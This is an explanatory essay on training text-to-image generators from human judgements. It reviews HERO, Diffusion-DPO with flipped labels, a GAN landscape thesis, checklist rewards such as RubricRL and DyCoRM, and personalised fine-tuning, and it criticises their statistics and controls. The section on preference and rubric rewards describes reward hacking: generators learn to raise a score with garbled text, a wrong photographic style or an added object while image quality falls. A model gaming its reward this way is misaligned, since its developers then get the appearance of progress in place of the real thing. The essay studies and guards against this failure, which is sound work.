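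The simplest solution is to fix the number of training steps in advance. Otherwise, developers can choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and test it once on another. They should apply the same rule to the models trained on shuffled labels, because a lucky choice of checkpoint would raise those models' scores too.

The same applies to other settings. Chen and colleagues compared training-set sizes using the same prompts as one of their main results. Choosing the best size this way can exaggerate the gain. The tuned model still beat the base model on all six automatic measures on a different set of prompts, PartiPrompts.

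Developers can also mislead themselves by checking the results while votes are still coming in. If they test each time another fifth of the votes arrives and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

### When the test finds no difference

Suppose instead that the models trained on true choices had averaged 53%, against 52% for the shuffled ones, with the same spread between runs. The difference would be 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 8. The developers could not conclude that the choices had no effect, but they could say that the choices probably added no more than about 8 points to the win rate under this procedure. This would be useful to someone who had hoped for 20 points, but a gain of 5 points would still be possible.

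To show that an effect is too small to matter, developers first have to choose the smallest effect that would matter. If they choose 5 points, an equivalence test checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. In this example the interval is about −5 to 7, so the test is inconclusive. Even if the choices had no effect, the developers would need about 20 runs on each side, with 200 comparisons per run, to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

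Even a narrow interval around zero applies only to this procedure. If the positive control also fails, the interval provides little evidence about the judges' choices.

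## What have experiments with human feedback shown?

Experiments with human feedback are easiest to interpret when anyone can check whether an image meets the criterion. An early example is *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), in which Kimin Lee and colleagues asked judges whether generated images matched prompts that specified details such as colours, counts and backgrounds. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning improved the match between image and prompt by up to 47% but slightly reduced image quality.

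Retraining alone seems less likely to teach a generator to count than to make its pictures prettier, but only a control with shuffled answers could rule out an effect on counting. The slight loss of quality is also a warning, because the judges had answered a question about the prompt that didn't cover quality.

### A definite goal and a few hundred judgements

In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) also wrote down what counted as success, but used far fewer judgements. For the prompt "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box", for example, a successful image had to show a single black cat in a usable box, with no part of the cat's body passing through the cardboard. On each of four tasks, three judges each guided their own copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each judge saw 512 images in eight rounds of 64, marked every image as good or bad, and named the best of the good ones.

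After each round, HERO uses the answers in two ways:

- It changes the weights. A small network learns to place good images close to the best one and bad images further away. An image's closeness to the best one then becomes its reward in reinforcement learning.
- It changes the starting noise. Half of the next images start from slight variations of the noise behind the best image, and the rest from variations of the noise behind the good ones. The variations are small enough that old and new noise have a correlation of about 0.95.

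The second change resembles interactive evolution, in which a person picks images and a program breeds variants from them. Karl Sims used this technique for computer graphics as early as 1991. The program doesn't need to learn, because the picked images become the parents of the next ones, so the effects of the picks accumulate. Images can also change a great deal through mutation alone, so researchers would need a comparison run with randomly chosen parents to measure the effect of the picks.

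The table shows how often each method succeeded. DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a handful of pictures, here four that the judge had chosen. The row below it shows reinforcement learning with PickScore as the reward instead of new human judgements.

| Method | Blue rose in a vase | Black cat in a box | Narcissus and its reflection | Mountains from a train window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.4% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
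| Base model, prompt expanded by GPT-4 | 47.9% | 36.5% | 27.6% | 93.8% |
| DreamBooth | 47.9% | 45.3% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with PickScore | 71.0% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 37.5% |
| HERO | 80.7% | 75.0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

HERO did best on every task, though on the mountain task a longer prompt did nearly as well without any judgements. The PickScore row shows the effect of feedback that reflects general taste instead of the particular request. On the mountain task, this feedback barely changed the success rate (the 3.7-point difference is well within chance for about 200 images per method). Hiranaka and colleagues suggest this is because people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame.

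The judges who gave the feedback also decided which images succeeded, and the paper does not mention hiding which method had made each image. The written conditions limit how much this could bias the results. A more serious problem is that HERO's images started from the chosen noise, while the base model's started from ordinary noise. The base model already drew the cat correctly 42% of the time. If the starting noise fully determined whether an image succeeded, starting close to noise that had produced successful images would push that rate towards 100%, even with the original weights.

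The starting noise can't have determined the image quite so completely, because HERO's sampler also added fresh noise at later steps. Hiranaka and colleagues prove that the starting noise and the finished image remain related, but not how strongly. Two of their ablations (tests that change one part of a method at a time) are relevant to how strong the relationship is.

One experiment varied the starting noise in the cat task, with three runs per setting. When every image started near the single best noise, the success rate ended at 70.8%, and training was unstable early on. Spreading the images evenly over all the chosen noises gave a similar final rate, and the half-and-half mixture did best. Another setting used ordinary random noise, so the judgements could affect only the weights. This comparison is the most informative, but its reported result is contradictory. Success with random noise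 reportedly "does not grow significantly slower", yet this is presented as proof that chosen noise helps.

The other ablation varied the reward in the narcissus task. Giving every good image a reward of 1 and every bad one 0 resulted in 78% success, compared with 91% for the full method. Measuring closeness to the average good image instead of the best one resulted in 82%. If the chosen noise had produced the whole gain, changing the reward shouldn't have affected success. Training the weights therefore probably helped, although random variation between training runs may explain part of these differences.

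Running the base model with the chosen noise would show how much the noise contributes, and repeating the procedure with shuffled judgements would show how much the rest of the procedure contributes.

HERO was also tested on hands, one of the best-known weaknesses of Stable Diffusion 1.5. After 1,152 judgements, 34.2% of the generated hands looked normal, up from 11.9%. An earlier method, D3PO, reached 33.3% with about 5,000 judgements, but that figure comes from D3PO's own paper, so different people decided which hands were normal.

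### Personal taste within a definite task

In the mountain task, two of the HERO judges also had preferences that the written conditions didn't mention: one liked green scenery and the other liked snow. When Hiranaka and colleagues used each judge's model to generate pictures for a new prompt about a hiker on a hilltop, the pictures showed the scenery that judge liked.

This is close to the crossover test between two judges, and it suggests that a taste nobody wrote down can carry over to a new prompt. But the evidence consists of example pictures from two models, and the judges did no blind comparison of each other's results. Each model also started from its own saved noise, and some noises tend to produce certain colours whatever the prompt, so the green may have come partly from the noise.

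Hiranaka and colleagues ran a similar test on sexual content. After a judge had trained the generator to avoid nudity for a single suggestive prompt, they tried 14 other risky prompts, and the share of safe images rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. This is better evidence of transfer because it includes success rates, but this test also used the saved noise.

### A general preference at a large scale

Diffusion-DPO relies on answers to a much vaguer question. Its usual training data are about 851,000 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic, whose users chose the image they preferred. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, judges preferred images from SDXL trained this way to the original model's about 70% of the time on one set of prompts. But this comparison can't show by itself that the users' choices caused the improvement.

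Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with Diffusion-DPO after reversing a randomly chosen share of the Pick-a-Pic labels, and scored the results with ImageReward. The table also gives the share of the gain over the base model that remained with the reversed labels.

| Labels flipped | SD 1.5, score | SD 1.5, gain kept | SDXL, score | SDXL, gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% |
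| 10% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.79 | 78% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.70 | 53% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.66 | 42% |
| Base model | −0.15 | | 0.51 | |

For both generators, the score dropped each time more labels were flipped. If flipping labels made no difference, four runs would land in this order by chance 1 time in 24, and two independent sets of four would both do so 1 time in 576. Random variation between training runs is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though each setting appears to have been run only once.

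Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels leaves 80%, 60% and 40% of the data's average lean, and the surviving gains are close to these proportions, especially for SDXL. Zhang and colleagues had no run with half the labels flipped, which would be the same as shuffling them. But if the scores kept falling at the rate seen between 10% and 30%, at 50% they would reach −0.15 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 0.53 for SDXL, almost exactly where the base models started. This extrapolation suggests that nearly all of the gain came from the choices rather than the rest of the procedure, though an actual run at 50% would be a much better test.

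In the idealised example of the vivid lighthouses, by contrast, flipping 10% of the labels hardly changed the output, because the penalty for moving away from the base model was weak. Here the training had apparently gone less far, and each drop in agreement reduced the gain.

The scores came from a reward model, so nobody knows whether people would have noticed the decline. Another result in the same paper is a reason to be cautious about such scores. Ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images alone scored 0.31 on ImageReward, well above Diffusion-DPO's 0.16, even though Zhang and colleagues describe the winning images as low in quality.

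Their own method, Adaptive-DPO, tries to reduce the harm from labels that contradict the majority. During training, it checks how the current model and running averages of its earlier versions would judge each pair. It then computes

u = (average disagreement with the label) × (variance of the judgements across versions)

weight of the pair = 1 / (1 + k·u)

where k is a positive constant. A pair counts for less if the models tend to reject its label and keep changing their verdict. The method also asks for a clearer margin on pairs with a low u. With 30% of the labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO scored 0.31, better than ordinary Diffusion-DPO with no flipped labels at all.

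That is useful if the contradictory labels are mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues also count sincere but unusual preferences among the labels to suppress, and the formula cannot distinguish the two. This may be acceptable for a product that should follow the majority. The 40% of judges who like muted lighthouses were already outvoted, and with this formula their labels would barely count.

### Similar scores without new comparisons

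The flipped labels show that Diffusion-DPO depends on which image is chosen, but not that human comparisons are the only way to get the same improvement. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 512 pairs that a program had built from professional photographs. The winner in each pair was the photograph, and the loser was the same photograph after an older generator had repainted its most noticeable part, usually making it worse.

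Training had two stages. The first moved the generator towards the photographs in general, and the second applied Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. The table compares the results with several alternatives. DeQA is an automatic measure of technical image quality, and the other three scorers predict human preferences. (The ImageReward scores are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who measured −0.15 for the same base model.)

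| Training data | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| 851,000 human comparisons, ordinary Diffusion-DPO | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Pairs from photographs, without curation | 20.88 | 0.22 | 6.91 | 3.94 |
| 512 selected pairs from photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Generated images from Pick-a-Pic, two-stage method | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
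| Popular generated images from Civitai, two-stage method | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The 512 pairs matched or beat 851,000 human comparisons on all four measures, but human taste had shaped those pairs too. Photographers had decided what to shoot, and the photographs came from a collection already filtered for aesthetic quality. Chen and colleagues then used PickScore, a model trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices, to select the 512 photographs and to discard pairs whose two versions scored nearly the same.

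The run without this last round of curation gives a fairer idea of what photographs can do by themselves. It gained only 0.06 on ImageReward, compared with 0.17 for Diffusion-DPO, and also did worse on PickScore. It still did better on HPSv3 and DeQA, though its HPSv3 score may be inflated because that scorer was trained on the dataset that supplied the photographs.

The first four rows differ in method as well as data, since ordinary Diffusion-DPO has no first stage. The last two rows both use the two-stage method. With this method, generated images from Pick-a-Pic did better than photographs on every measure except DeQA, and images that had attracted many reactions on Civitai, a site for sharing generated pictures, did better still. People's choices on these sites may have carried information that the photographs lacked, or the generator may learn more easily from images that resemble its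 own. Running the same method on unpopular images from Civitai would help to decide between these explanations.

The judges in Chen and colleagues' user study also compared a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on photographs with one trained by ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Majorities preferred the photograph-trained version on 60% of the anime prompts and 67% of the concept art prompts. Together, those are 19 wins out of 30, which chance could easily produce (two-sided p of about 0.2, counting all the remaining prompts as losses).

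Nobody had to compare these images, but the pairs still rely on a criterion almost everyone accepts: an intact picture is better than a damaged one. The results suggest that much of the gain on general-purpose scorers is improvement that nearly all judges want, and that developers can get it more cheaply than by collecting hundreds of thousands of choices. But the generator can't learn from a set of professional photographs that one user wants muted lighthouses. To find that out, someone has to ask her or look at what she picks.

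### "Pleasing" landscapes

In *Iterative training with human rated images to improve GAN generated image aesthetics*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Celebi (2022) came closer to the original lighthouse example by having a few people sort images without any stated criterion. The images came from Landshapes, which makes imaginary satellite views, takes no prompts and was trained on about 4,000 real satellite images. Landshapes is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. One network makes images, a second learns to tell them from the training images, and the first learns to produce images that the second misclassifies.

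Four design students divided 6,000 generated landscapes among themselves and marked each one as "pleasing" or not. All four also judged the same 200 images, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.864. If they called about half of these images pleasing, as they did in the full set, two students would have agreed about 93% of the time, far more than the roughly 65% in datasets that compare similar images. The landscapes differed widely, from blue coastlines to brown plains, and students from one faculty may share a taste, so people can share a criterion even when nobody has stated it.

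Celebi retrained the GAN once on all 2,985 pleasing images and once each on random subsets of 500 and 1,000, saving copies after the second network had seen 80,000, 200,000 and 500,000 training images, counting repeats. Forty-nine people recruited online then answered 100 questions. Each question showed one image from each of four models, sometimes including the original, and asked which was the "most pleasant to the eye".

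People picked the original model's images 20% of the time they appeared, when 25% would be average. The table shows how often people picked images from each of the nine retrained versions. It also shows recall, which measures how much of the variety in the training images a model can reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pleasing images used | Picked after 80,000 | Picked after 200,000 | Picked after 500,000 | Recall after 80,000 | Recall after 500,000 |
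|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 26% | 23% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 25% | 28% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 2,985 | 28% | 23% | 28% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

(The picks add up to 4,964, slightly more than the 4,900 that 49 people could make, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

All nine retrained versions beat the original. The original's 20% share of the picks implies, by the formula for choices among several images, that a typical retrained version would win about 57% of direct comparisons with it. A test of the picks gave a p-value below 0.0001, and Celebi concludes that the method significantly improves aesthetic quality.

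The evidence is weaker than it looks. The nine versions come from only three training runs, and all were compared with the same 40 images from the original model. If those 40 happened to be dull, every version would have benefited. The test also treated the picks as independent, although some images were very popular and others got no picks. If pick rates varied between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 40 images would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the original was only about 5 points behind.

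Differences within a single run were just as large. The version trained on all 2,985 images went from 28% to 23% and back to 28%. Celebi noticed land shapes melting into each other in the intermediate copies and attributes the dip to unstable training. The thesis also reports a significant effect of dataset size (p = 0.029), but with only one run per size, that effect can't be separated from random variation between runs.

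### More coasts or better coasts?

The five most popular images in the test were all coasts in light blue tones, and the five least popular all showed land in dull, uniform colours. The pleasing images used for training also contained many coasts and forests. The retrained models produced more water and a less balanced mix of landscapes than the original model, and the imbalance was greatest after training on only 500 images. Recall fell during all three runs.

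The landscapes may therefore not have become any more attractive. Suppose people pick coasts 40% of the time and everything else 15% of the time. If 20% of a model's images were coasts, people would pick its images 20% of the time. If 42% were coasts, they would pick them 25.5% of the time. That increase is about the same as the one Celebi found, and it could occur even if each coast and each plain looked only as good as before.

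The steering succeeded if "pleasing" simply meant "coastal" to the students, but if they also wanted attractive deserts, the generator learned a shortcut instead of their criterion. Celebi proposes that future experiments compare images of the same type of landscape, which would distinguish the two cases.

Jin (2022), a companion thesis about the same retraining, gives average scores of 0.245, 0.269 and 0.255 for the three dataset sizes, against 0.2 for the original. These scores come from the same project, so they don't replicate the finding. Jin also used programs to adjust selected visual qualities of coasts, forests or deserts, and arctic scenes separately. People rated the new images higher in eight of nine groups, so landscapes could apparently be improved without replacing them with coasts.

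Celebi compared the retrained models only with the original and with each other. The students had chosen 2,985 of the 6,000 images as pleasing. Retraining the GAN on the same number of randomly selected images, as a control, would have shown how much of the change in picks and the loss of variety came from retraining a GAN on a small set of its own images. Retraining it on the 3,015 images that the students did not find pleasing would have tested whether the opposite choices make the landscapes less pleasing, without asking the students for more judgements.

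## Does it help to spell the criterion out?

Developers can deal with an unclear criterion by splitting it into stated parts. In the landscape experiment, separate questions about colour, shape and type of landscape might have shown whether the design students wanted coasts or just liked blue. Developers can also keep the overall verdict and add explicit checks for what it misses, or leave the criterion unstated and fit the generator to one person.

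### A checklist for each prompt

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, replaced the reward model's single score with a checklist. They used o4-mini, a language model that accepts images, both to write the checklist and to mark it:

1. o4-mini reads the prompt and proposes up to ten yes/no criteria, such as whether the picture shows exactly one white cat.
2. It does this several times, with the possible topics in a new random order each time, and then selects the ten most important criteria from the results.
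3. It gives each generated image a 1 or a 0 on every criterion. The image's reward is the share of ones.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator on these rewards.

Feng and colleagues trained four generators this way and compared the results with those from six other rewards. The table shows how well the generators followed prompts, as measured by GenEval.

| Generator | Before training | HPSv2 as reward | Best of the six other rewards | RubricRL |
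|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 52.4% | 55.6% | 57.3% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1% | 79.4% | 85.4% | 90.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2% | 80.2% | 85.2% | 89.7% |

RubricRL's checklist did best every time, while HPSv2, which reflects general preferences, made two of the generators worse at following prompts. But the instructions to o4-mini reserve six or seven of the checklist's ten places for "GenEval-priority" criteria, so the training rewarded much the same things as the test measures. RubricRL also came first on DPG-Bench, a test with more detailed prompts, but for Qwen-Image its lead over the next best reward was only 0.3 points.

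Feng and colleagues also had ten people check 1,000 criteria. They found that 98.1% of the criteria fitted the prompt and that o4-mini's marks matched their own judgements 94.8% of the time. If o4-mini's errors were independent, about four in ten images would have at least one wrong mark out of ten. It often miscounted overlapping objects, especially in poor images, and Qwen2.5, the weakest generator, didn't improve at counting. Replacing o4-mini with a three-billion-parameter grader also reduced the benefit, with Phi3 reaching only 79.1%.

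The checklist can include beauty, but then somebody has to define it. In an example that Feng and colleagues give to o4-mini, good aesthetic quality means sharp focus, realistic lighting, natural textures and no visible faults. A judge who likes grainy pictures of lighthouses in fog would disagree. Developers can edit the definition, which is an advantage over a reward model whose standard nobody can read, but they need to know what to write.

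A yes/no checklist also can't rank images that all pass. If every lighthouse image in a group meets all ten criteria, every reward is 1 and the training signal is zero, even if the judge has a clear favourite.

People who chose the best image for each of 100 prompts, without knowing which method had made each image, picked RubricRL's most often. They were instructed to consider the prompt, the checklist and visual quality, so this supports the method under a stated criterion. It is weaker evidence of what they would have picked without those instructions.

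### Criteria that judges write

*RubricRL* takes its criteria from a language model, whereas people wrote the criteria for *DyCoRM* after seeing the images. One judge proposed five criteria for a prompt and a pair of images, and others added, removed or reworded items until three judges in a row had nothing to change. For a picture of an old workbench, the criteria included how realistic the rust on the tools looked. Judges then compared the two images on each criterion and gave an overall verdict. The dataset has 23,378 pairs and 94,572 criteria.

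The researchers trained a model first to write such criteria and then to predict which image a judge would prefer on a given criterion. A user can therefore type what matters to her, and the program picks the best of several finished images without changing the generator.

The researchers built a test set from pairs on which more than 80% of the judges agreed. They deliberately included hard cases, and in 35.4% of the cases the better image depended on the criterion. A dataset that recorded only the overall winner would not show these conflicts. The table shows how often three models predicted the judges' answers.

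| Model | One stated criterion | Several stated criteria | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 51.1% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 57.6% | 65.5% |
| DyCoRM | 69.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% |

DyCoRM had an advantage here because it was trained on data collected in the same way. HPSv3 had never learned to use criteria and received them as extra words in the prompt. On four other datasets, which contain only overall preferences, the two models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. When the researchers left out the stage in which DyCoRM learns to write criteria, its accuracy on overall verdicts fell only from 79.1% to 78.5%. Stating the criterion seems to help mainly when someone wants a judgement on that criterion.

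DyCoRM acknowledges that both the choice of criteria and the rankings are subjective, especially for atmosphere, aesthetics and trade-offs between beauty and following the prompt. Two judges may agree that atmosphere matters most in a picture of a lighthouse and still want different atmospheres. DyCoRM's filter keeps a label only if more than 70% of judges agree on it, so it removes many cases where tastes differ.

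### Twelve separate scores against one

Separate scores should carry more information than a single score, and Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, expected them to produce better reward models. They used about 5,000 images from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a particular use, such as a phone background, T-shirt or presentation, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

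One reward model learned to predict the average directly. Others predicted up to twelve qualities and combined them in a weighted sum. Eight of the twelve were about the picture itself, such as whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny. The other four were about whether its objects, attributes, actions and relations matched the prompt.

The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better than any other model, even when all the models had learned from the same number of images. Separate scores look even worse if every answer costs the same, because 12,000 answers provide an overall score for 12,000 images but twelve separate scores for only 1,000.

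Detailed feedback from people could still help, because the detailed labels here came from automatic methods. An AI model, PaLI, scored the eight picture qualities, and another method checked the match with the prompt, so errors in these labels may have cancelled out the benefit. The two-step design can also miss anything the twelve qualities don't cover. If people liked an image for its composition and composition wasn't on the list, the weighted sum could only reflect this through a related quality.

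Averaging over different uses may also have hidden useful information, much as opposite tastes cancel out when people's choices are pooled. Collins and colleagues give the example of someone who wants photorealistic owls for a presentation but less realistic ones for a fun T-shirt.

In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues set an artificial target, so they knew which qualities mattered, and detailed feedback could help. The benefit therefore seems to depend on having the right list of qualities and accurate answers about them. This is hard to achieve when the criterion is unclear, and if Sibley was right about words like "delicate", no such list will be enough for some qualities.

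### Giving reasons can change the preference

Asking judges to explain themselves may also make their ratings agree less with those of experts. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked between 1st and 44th. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others answered questions about an unrelated topic. Then everyone rated the jams. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

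In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, students chose university courses. One group analysed their reasons, and another considered every piece of information about every course, which is a bit like filling in a checklist. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons draws attention to the wrong qualities, while considering everything makes the options seem more alike.

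A student who disagrees with experts about jam may still know what she likes, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured people's own later satisfaction in *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. Students evaluated art posters and humorous posters and took one home. Of those who first analysed their reasons, 36% chose a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the others. Three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others were.

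The researchers think this happens because people mention qualities that are easy to put into words. It may be easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is beautiful, so the humorous poster seems better for a while, until the original preference returns. If this also happens with generated images, a judge who has to justify her choice may favour the lighthouse with the dramatic lightning over the one she would rather live with.

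In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found a similar effect with different tasks. Giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating factual quantities. This suggests that giving reasons does more harm when people judge how appealing something is than when they can work out the answer, for example by counting the cats in a box. None of these experiments involved training a generator, and the original studies were small, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be for image judgements.

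The objection doesn't apply to RubricRL's training, because nobody gives reasons during it. It could apply to DyCoRM, whose judges compared the images on each criterion before making an overall choice. Asking for the overall choice first would be an easy precaution.

Stating a criterion may also improve a judge's choices, since the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed could partly be learning. To test this, researchers could fine-tune one model on the choices a judge makes before writing down her criterion and another on the choices she makes afterwards. Several weeks later, she would compare new images from both models without knowing which model made each one. If writing the criterion down had only distracted her, she should prefer the model trained on her earlier choices.

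### An overall verdict with extra checks

People can also vote for whichever image they like, without giving reasons, while a program checks for specific problems. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different models without knowing which model made which. They trained a reward model on the votes and combined it with three kinds of check:

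- A faithfulness checklist asks whether the image contains what the prompt requested. It has about 18 questions per prompt.
- A constraint checklist looks for unwanted additions. It applies only to strict prompts, such as one for a spaceship with no background, and not to open ones like "cat in red moccasins".
- Detectors look for known forms of reward hacking. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of an earlier version and found two recurring ones: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photographic images where the prompt asked for another style.

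The program puts the preference score and the two checklists on a common scale and weights them equally. If the preference score is above average and a detector finds a problem, the program sets the preference score to zero. A below-average score stays as it is, and an image without the problem gets no bonus. For example, if a detector found a garbled sign in an image of a lighthouse with a preference score of +1.5, that part of the reward would drop to 0.

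Ban and colleagues tested these parts on the generator FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, compared each trained version with the base model on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the win rates with preference scores from either the Arena reward model or PickScore.

| Reward used in training | With Arena votes | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
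| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, plus constraints on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, but constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, plus the veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Detectors as an extra reward instead of a veto | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the weights trained with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Without the checks, the preference score kept rising during training while image quality levelled off and then fell. The faithfulness checklist alone did even worse, with a win rate of 36.6%, because the images lost detail and sometimes the requested style.

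Combining the two caused a different problem. One prompt was for toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator added a solid wooden horse, perhaps because a solid toy was easier to detect with the checklist. The constraint checklist discourages such additions, but applying it to every prompt also removed harmless background details.

The veto didn't improve the overall win rate, but it changed what the model was good at. Clean text accounted for 9% of the model's wins with the veto and 3% without it. Averaging the two models' weights combined some of their strengths. Using the detectors as a reward worked much worse, which fits the researchers' concern that a generator can learn to score well on the detectors instead of making better images.

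Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Each result comes from a single training seed, and with 1,000 prompts the sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points either way. Ban and colleagues also chose the best of five checkpoints for each version on the same prompts they used for the reported results. However, the large gaps between the preference score alone and the fuller reward, and between the veto and the extra reward, appeared with both preference models, and a second AI judge, GPT-5.4, favoured the same side in each case.

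Human votes on Arena provide stronger evidence for the method as a whole. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. On this scale, a 69-point lead means people should prefer the trained model about 60% of the time. The version trained without the veto reached 1,190, and the margins of error are too wide to tell it apart from the averaged model. Another generator, Ideogram-4, gained about 20 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Ban and colleagues report no human votes on the model trained with the preference score alone, so the evidence for what each part contributes comes from AI judges.

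The number of votes also mattered. The version with both checklists but no veto won 53.7% of its comparisons when the reward model was trained on only 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. So the votes were still needed alongside the checklists, but most of the improvement came with the first 100,000.

These votes still describe an average taste, and no checklist can tell whether a particular user wants vivid or muted lighthouses.

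### Fitting one person without asking why

To learn that, a developer needs choices from the person herself. In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs very few. A language model that accepts images turns a user's preference pairs into a list of numbers that represents her taste. The generator receives these numbers along with the prompt and learns from many users at once through a version of Diffusion-DPO. With four preference pairs from a new user, the personalised model had an average win rate of 76% against Stable Cascade, the generator it started from.

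Four choices are enough only because the model has already learned how tastes vary among other people. Four choices, each between two images, have 16 possible outcomes, so on a fixed set of pairs they can distinguish at most 16 kinds of taste. If each choice has a 90% chance of matching the user's settled preference, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four doesn't match it. By comparison, HERO's judges each marked 512 images.

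The 76% win rate doesn't measure how much of the gain was personal, since general appeal would also raise it. Researchers could test this as in the crossover between two judges, by giving the model another person's four pairs and checking whether the user still preferred the version based on her own pairs.

*Personalize at Test Time* comes closer to testing a person's own choices. But with 50 test pairs per user, the standard error for one user's accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so the average across users is much more reliable than any one user's result. The study also doesn't test whether users like what a retrained generator makes, only whether a reward model can predict their choices. Neither study brought people back weeks later to choose between new images, so neither can show that their tastes lasted.

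Sam Goree questions whether to model taste at all. In his blog post *Is There a Human-Centered AI Art?*, he argues that even a program that could perfectly predict his reaction to a photograph would not be a useful tool for people. He would rather build tools that help people, especially artists, curate large collections of images, including those used to train a generator.

Goree's argument draws on a camera app he built without a shutter button. The app took a photo whenever a model of aesthetic quality gave the view a high score. People found it annoying to use, but they tried to work out what each model scored highly. They felt the app was working when they could recognise something like a taste in its choices, and otherwise it seemed random. Goree concludes that such models are only as usable as they are understandable. This is a point in favour of stated criteria, although a user who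 thinks she has recognised a model's taste may be wrong.

Goree also sees limits to curation. A painter makes many small decisions about what to depict and how, while someone who picks from generated images can choose only from what the program offers. Generators make unusual images less likely in order to make good ones more likely, and he thinks the most original images are among those lost. Letting users choose the training images would help, because it changes what the generator can produce. He describes his proposals as instincts and hasn't yet tested whether they lead to images that artists prefer.

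### When to use which approach

Separate criteria make most sense when other people can check the answer, for example when a user needs a poster with the right words and the right number of people on it. They also help when a vague question has made the judges disagree. In both cases, developers should ask people about each quality directly if they can, and check any automatic grader against those answers.

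An overall verdict with extra checks is better suited to a general-purpose generator. The developer needs many votes and someone who regularly looks at the failures, since a check only finds problems that somebody has thought of. The checks should mostly cover mistakes that nearly everyone dislikes. A check for oversaturated colours would protect most users from reward hacking, but it would also make the generator worse for someone who wants a neon lighthouse.

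For one person with a stable taste that she can't explain, it is better to learn from her choices than to ask for her reasons. She may need to make only four choices or several hundred, depending on how unusual her taste is and how much the model has learned from other people. The developer should first check whether her taste is stable by showing her some pairs twice. If she often changes her answer and can easily explain what she needs the picture for, a few stated requirements may be more useful than a personal model.

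The approaches can also work together. A photographer who wants a particular mood could choose images freely while a program rejects those with deformed hands. Her choices would then depend mostly on the mood, and she wouldn't have to define it.
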